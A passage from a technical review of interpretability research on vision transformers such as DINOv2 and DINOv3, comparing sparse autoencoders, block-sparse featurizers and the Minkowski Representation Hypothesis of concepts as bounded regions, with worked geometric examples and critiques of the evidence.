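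Fel and colleagues tested this argument on artificial data made by adding points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. Block-sparse featurizers recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. A mixture model that assumes one component per point recovered 38%, and 88% after the researchers changed it to add components together. The data followed the block design's assumptions, so the test shows that the method works if those assumptions hold.

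On DINOv3, the blocks also encoded activations in fewer bits than a sparse autoencoder, and did so best with two to four directions per block. The best single block for an ImageNet class detected it more accurately than the best single autoencoder entry. That comparison used equal numbers of active blocks and entries, but each block has several coordinates, so the block code had more active numbers.

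This is the strongest evidence here that allowing for curved concepts improves a decomposition of vision transformer activations, but it concerns the final-layer patch tokens, not individual heads. Basile and colleagues did not try kernel PCA on the heads they studied, and Fel and colleagues object to kernel methods on theoretical grounds, so it is unclear how well kernel PCA would separate a head's concepts. The block method is also still linear in that each block is a flat subspace. A block can contain a whole curved concept without a curved decoder, provided the curve fits into a few dimensions.

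## DINOv2: concepts as regions rather than directions

A direction or a flat subspace extends without limit, but a model's activations stay within a limited range. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that concepts in DINOv2 are bounded regions. They began with the linear representation hypothesis as a baseline, trained a large dictionary of directions, and looked for ways the dictionary departed from the hypothesis.

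### A dictionary of 32,000 entries

The study used the base version of DINOv2, whose tokens have 768 dimensions. Each image produces 261 tokens: 256 patch tokens, the class token and four register tokens, which are extra tokens not tied to any patch. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 dictionary entries, eight of them active per token, on 1.4 million ImageNet images. It reconstructed more than 88% of the variance.

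To make the dictionary more stable, they restricted its entries as in *Archetypal SAE*, using 128,000 cluster centres to represent the real activations. When *Ablating Archetypes* removed this restriction but kept the shared starting point, the dictionaries became more stable and reconstructed the activations better. The restriction therefore gives little assurance that another run would find the same 32,000 entries.

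### The entries that each task uses

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a model that stays fixed. If *w* is the probe's weight vector for one class, an entry with direction $d_j$ and code $z_j$ contributes on average

$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}(z_j)\,(d_j \cdot w)$$

to the class score. Fel and colleagues used this to rank the entries for three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, segmentation (marking which parts of an image belong to which object) and estimating depth. Classification used the largest share of the dictionary and depth the smallest.

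For many classes, the top entries included what the researchers call an "Elsewhere" concept. In a photograph of a rabbit, this entry is active on patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit itself. They hid random parts of the image, using 8,000 masked versions per explanation, and found that the entry depended mainly on the rabbit. Someone who named the entry from the patches where it is active might call it "grass". Fel and colleagues interpret it as a learned negation, meaning that the object is present but not in this patch. They also mention that DINOv2 may instead spread evidence about the object over the whole image.

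For segmentation, the 50 most important entries followed the edges of objects. The depth entries fell into three groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. Some entries responded to several of these. Hundreds of other entries were active only on register tokens and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur.

The 100 most important entries for each task were more similar to one another than randomly chosen entries, and they concentrated in fewer dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest that each task uses its own low-dimensional subspace. The selection method could produce some of this similarity, since every selected entry has a large dot product with the probe's weights. If two entries each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the same weight vector and are otherwise unrelated, their similarity to each other is 0.25 instead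 of zero. Entries selected with random weight vectors would be a fairer baseline than randomly chosen entries.

### Departures from sparse, nearly perpendicular directions

Fel and colleagues define the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts are directions whose contributions add up, with many more directions than dimensions, dot products close to zero between all pairs of directions, and few active directions per token. A dictionary can break the last two conditions even if the model is linear in the broader sense, which requires only that concepts are directions whose contributions add up.

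The researchers compared the dictionary with random directions and with a Grassmannian frame, a set of directions as close to perpendicular to one another as possible. The frame's 32,000 directions took six hours to compute on a graphics processor. The largest dot product between any two of them was 0.066, so every pair was within four degrees of a right angle.

| Property | Learned dictionary | Comparison |
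|---|---|---|
| Entries active throughout the dataset | Three, for the left, right and bottom of the image | Most entries are selective |
| Dot products between entries | More large values, positive and negative | Random directions and the Grassmannian frame |
| Singular values | Fall sharply, so the entries favour some dimensions | Random directions and the Grassmannian frame |

Because three entries are always active, the codes are not entirely sparse. They still fit a linear model with a few position directions that apply to every patch.

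Some pairs of entries have large negative dot products because they point in nearly opposite directions, such as the entries for white and black shirts, or for vertical and horizontal lines. The autoencoder's codes cannot be negative, so it needs two entries to represent both ends of one axis. Fel and colleagues therefore count these pairs as compatible with the linear view.

Large positive dot products are also ambiguous, because a sparse dictionary can combine concepts that the model keeps separate, as in the earlier example of "dog" and a Dalmatian's spots. The uneven singular values may also reflect the training objective. Fel and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may place more dictionary entries where the activations vary most.

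Another possible explanation for the similar entries is that concepts which occur together have similar directions. The researchers found only a weak correlation (0.28) between how often two entries were active together and how similar they were. They note that linear reconstruction of activations may produce a positive correlation by itself.

### The arrangement of patches within an image

The researchers next examined the tokens without the dictionary. They ran PCA on each image's patch tokens and coloured every patch by its first three components. The colours changed smoothly across the picture and often followed the outlines of objects.

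The components seem to reflect more than each patch's position, because their smooth pattern remained when the researchers removed the position directions from the activations for a photograph of a rabbit. In individual images, position corresponded mainly to the third to fifth components, not the largest. Linear classifiers identified a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8, but their accuracy collapsed in later layers. The position directions occupied many dimensions in the early layers but only about two in the last, which fits the flat grid that *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found in DINOv2.

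Fel and colleagues take the smooth PCA maps as a sign that patch tokens lie between a few landmark vectors. However, neighbouring patches usually show similar things, so the strengths of fixed concept directions could also change gradually across the image, and PCA would then produce smooth maps too.

### From attention weights to convex regions

The proposed alternative starts from the fact that a head's contribution is a weighted average of the value vectors $v_i = W_{VO}\, z_i$, with non-negative weights that sum to one. A head can therefore only produce points in the convex hull of these vectors, which is the set of all such averages. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. If one token's attention score exceeds each of the other 260 by 10, the others share at most 1.2% of the weight, so the output lies very close to that token's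 value vector, at a corner of the hull.

The attention layer adds up its heads. If one head can produce any point in a region *P* and another any point in *Q*, their sum lies in

$$P \oplus Q = \{\,p + q : p \in P,\; q \in Q\,\}$$

which is the Minkowski sum of the two regions. The same reasoning extends to any number of heads.

Fel and colleagues generalise this to the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It assumes a large, fixed set of landmarks $a_j$, which they call archetypes, divided into groups $T_i$. An activation uses a small selection *S* of these groups and takes a weighted average within each:

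$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad z_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_{ij} = 1$$

A patch that shows a rabbit might combine landmarks from an animal group, a position group and a depth group. An activation expresses a concept if it lies near a landmark or in the region between several landmarks. The idea resembles Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which everything between two members of a category also belongs to it.

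The weights within a group must add up to one, so the weight of "rabbit" can grow only if the combined weight of the other animals shrinks. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of independent directions, so the strength of "rabbit" can grow while the others stay the same.

### An example with two heads

Suppose one head has three landmarks, a cat at (0, 0), a rabbit at (4, 0) and a bird at (0, 3). A second head has two landmarks, brown at (0, 0) and white at (2, 2). The first head's outputs fill a triangle and the second head's fill a line segment. Their Minkowski sum is a pentagon with these corners:

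| Corner | Combination |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Brown cat |
| (4, 0) | Brown rabbit |
| (6, 2) | White rabbit |
| (2, 5) | White bird |
| (0, 3) | Brown bird |

If the first head divides its weight equally between cat and rabbit, it outputs (2, 0). If the second divides its weight equally between brown and white, it outputs (1, 1). The resulting activation is (3, 1), which lies inside the pentagon.

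Landmarks of this kind could make principal components look polysemous. If three animals are equally common and their landmarks form an equilateral triangle, the variance is equal in every direction, so PCA's two axes are arbitrary. One possible component has rabbits at one end and both cats and birds at the other. The head still has a single role, placing each patch among the three animals.

### Steering and the edge of the region

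Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to an activation to strengthen a concept. In the example, the direction from cat to rabbit is (1, 0). From (3, 1), a step of length 2 reaches (5, 1), where the first head's weight is entirely on the rabbit. A step of length 10 reaches (13, 1), which is outside the region the two heads can produce. If an activation already represents a white rabbit, at (6, 2), any step in this direction takes it out of the region. A steering strength that suits one patch can therefore be too large for another.

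Under the hypothesis, one should instead move the activation towards a landmark, which here means shifting the first head's output from (2, 0) to (4, 0) and no further. Fel and colleagues recommend measuring how close the activation is to the landmarks instead of increasing the steering strength indefinitely.

They suggest that these limits could explain why steering with sparse autoencoders often stops helping, or becomes harmful, at high strengths, but they do not test this by steering DINOv2. Layer normalisation could cause a similar plateau even if concepts were unbounded directions. It rescales each vector, so once an addition is large enough to dominate the result, increasing it further does little except shrink everything else.

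### Recovering the landmarks from final activations

Even when the landmarks are known, an activation may not determine the weights that produced it. In the example, a white cat is at (2, 2). The activation is at the same point if the first head gives a weight of 3/7 to the rabbit and 4/7 to the bird, while the second gives 1/7 to white and 6/7 to brown. We therefore cannot distinguish a pure white cat from a mostly brown mixture of rabbit and bird from the final activation alone. The ambiguity arises because the two heads' regions share the same two dimensions.

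Recovering the landmarks themselves is harder. Consider a hexagon with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Two different sets of heads can produce it:

- **Two heads with three landmarks each.** The first has (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The second has (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).
- **Three heads with two landmarks each.** The pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, −1), and (0, 0) and (−1, 1).

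The first set could represent two properties with three values each, and the second could represent three properties with two values each. No one could tell from the hexagon alone which set was correct, however many activations it contained.

Fel and colleagues prove more generally that a Minkowski sum usually has many decompositions. Their proof uses the support function of a region, which gives the largest dot product between any point in the region and a direction *u*. Support functions add up:

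$$h_{P \oplus Q}(u) = h_P(u) + h_Q(u)$$

Dividing a region into parts therefore means dividing its support function into several support functions. The proof's suggestion that almost any division will work is too strong, because the difference between two support functions is not always a support function. A triangle, for instance, divides only into smaller copies of itself. The conclusion still holds for other regions, such as the hexagon.

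The information missing from the final activation is available earlier in the model. Recording the attention weights and each head's output separately would avoid the need to split the final activation back into its parts. Fel and colleagues recommend this approach. Methods such as TextSpan and ResiDual already work with separate head contributions, though they represent them as directions.

### From one image's value vectors to shared landmarks

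The argument from attention is exact, but it covers only one image at a time. The value vectors $v_i$ come from the tokens of the current image, so another image has different vectors and a different hull. The hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same across images, such as a general rabbit vector, and the argument does not show that these exist. It also applies equally to a transformer with random weights.

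Fel and colleagues suggest that shared landmarks may come from DINOv2's training, in which two additional networks compare the model's outputs with sets of 128,000 prototypes and assign a probability to each prototype. This may lead tokens to gather around the same landmarks. But the additional networks transform the tokens non-linearly before the comparison, and assigning probabilities to prototypes does not make a token a weighted average of them.

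The proof that a head can produce every point in its hull also assumes that the query can generate any pattern of attention scores. In this version of DINOv2, each head's query has 64 entries but there are 261 tokens, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Some heads might still fill their hulls, but the proof does not show that they do.

MLPs complicate this further because they are non-linear. For example, the midpoint of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is (0, 0). ReLU moves the end points to (1, 0) and (0, 1) but leaves the midpoint at (0, 0), which is no longer between them. The final token contains the outputs of many MLPs as well as attention heads, so the proof for one attention layer does not carry over to the whole model. Layer normalisation preserves weighted averages only if its scale stays fixed, but in practice the scale changes from token to token.

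Fel and colleagues call the proposal a working hypothesis and their evidence preliminary. They also decline to say that their results contradict the linear representation hypothesis.

### Evidence from DINOv2 activations

Fel and colleagues report three observations from the last layer that they consider compatible with the hypothesis.

First, Fel and colleagues drew straight lines between pairs of tokens and measured the distance to the nearest real token along the way. The lines moved away from the data, while paths through chains of neighbouring tokens stayed close. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that the tokens fill a Minkowski sum of convex hulls, because such a sum is convex and so contains the straight line between any two of its points. However, they allow different images to use different groups of landmarks, which would give a union of regions that need not be convex. The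 measurement could also reflect sparse sampling. The distance is zero at both ends of a line because the ends are tokens, but in many dimensions the middle may be far from any recorded token even if the region is convex. The paths stay close to the data because they pass through recorded tokens along the way.

Second, they applied archetypal analysis, which describes each token as a weighted average of landmarks that are themselves weighted averages of tokens. With as few as ten landmarks per image, it reconstructed the tokens with less error than the sparse autoencoder. But archetypal analysis chose new landmarks for every image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all images. Ten landmarks span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components per image would do at least as well. The lower error may therefore show only that each image's tokens occupy few dimensions. If archetypal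 analysis came close to PCA's error, that would show that the tokens fit inside a simple hull.

The third observation is that landmarks the tokens use together formed visible blocks after the researchers sorted the landmarks into clusters. The dictionary's pattern of joint activity showed no clear blocks. Sorting can make weak groups look clearer, so the landmark result needs the same kind of shuffled comparison that the researchers used for the dictionary.

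The ICLR version of *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this block structure as a third condition in the definition. A later revision removes it, leaving only the Minkowski sum and the weighted averages within groups.

### Block-sparse accounts from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to test the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis directly. The main rival comes from some of the same researchers. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues represent each concept with a small subspace instead of a set of landmarks. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary sparse autoencoder produces sums of rays (half-lines from the origin), while this block design produces sums of subspaces. The table adds the Minkowski hypothesis to this comparison.

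| Account | Contribution of one active unit | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A point on a ray | None beyond the origin |
| Block-sparse featurizer | A point in a small subspace | None |
| Minkowski hypothesis | A weighted average of landmarks | The edge of their hull |

The first two accounts can describe the same activations at different levels of detail, because several autoencoder entries can cover what one block represents. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) proposes blocks of different sizes because a fixed size gives every concept the same number of dimensions.

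Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, find that variation inside a block can represent location along an object. One DINOv3 block responds to arches, and the position within the block changes smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top. Another does the same for a hand, from the wrist to the fingertips. A single direction could record that an arch is present, but not also which part of it a patch shows.

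The researchers also steered an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, by moving through the region that one block's activations occupied. The block's subspace has no edge, so they chose points within that region. Different points in a "pretzel" block produced pretzels with different twists and knots. These examples support treating a concept as a region to explore instead of a single direction to strengthen, but they do not show that the region has landmarks at its corners.

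Separate head outputs would allow a more direct comparison of the two accounts. One could fit a small set of landmarks to a head's contributions on some images, then check whether its contributions on new images fall inside their hull. If they did, this would support fixed landmarks, because in many dimensions a new point rarely falls inside the hull of a few earlier ones by chance. If the new contributions stayed in the same subspace but regularly fell outside the hull, a block would describe them better.
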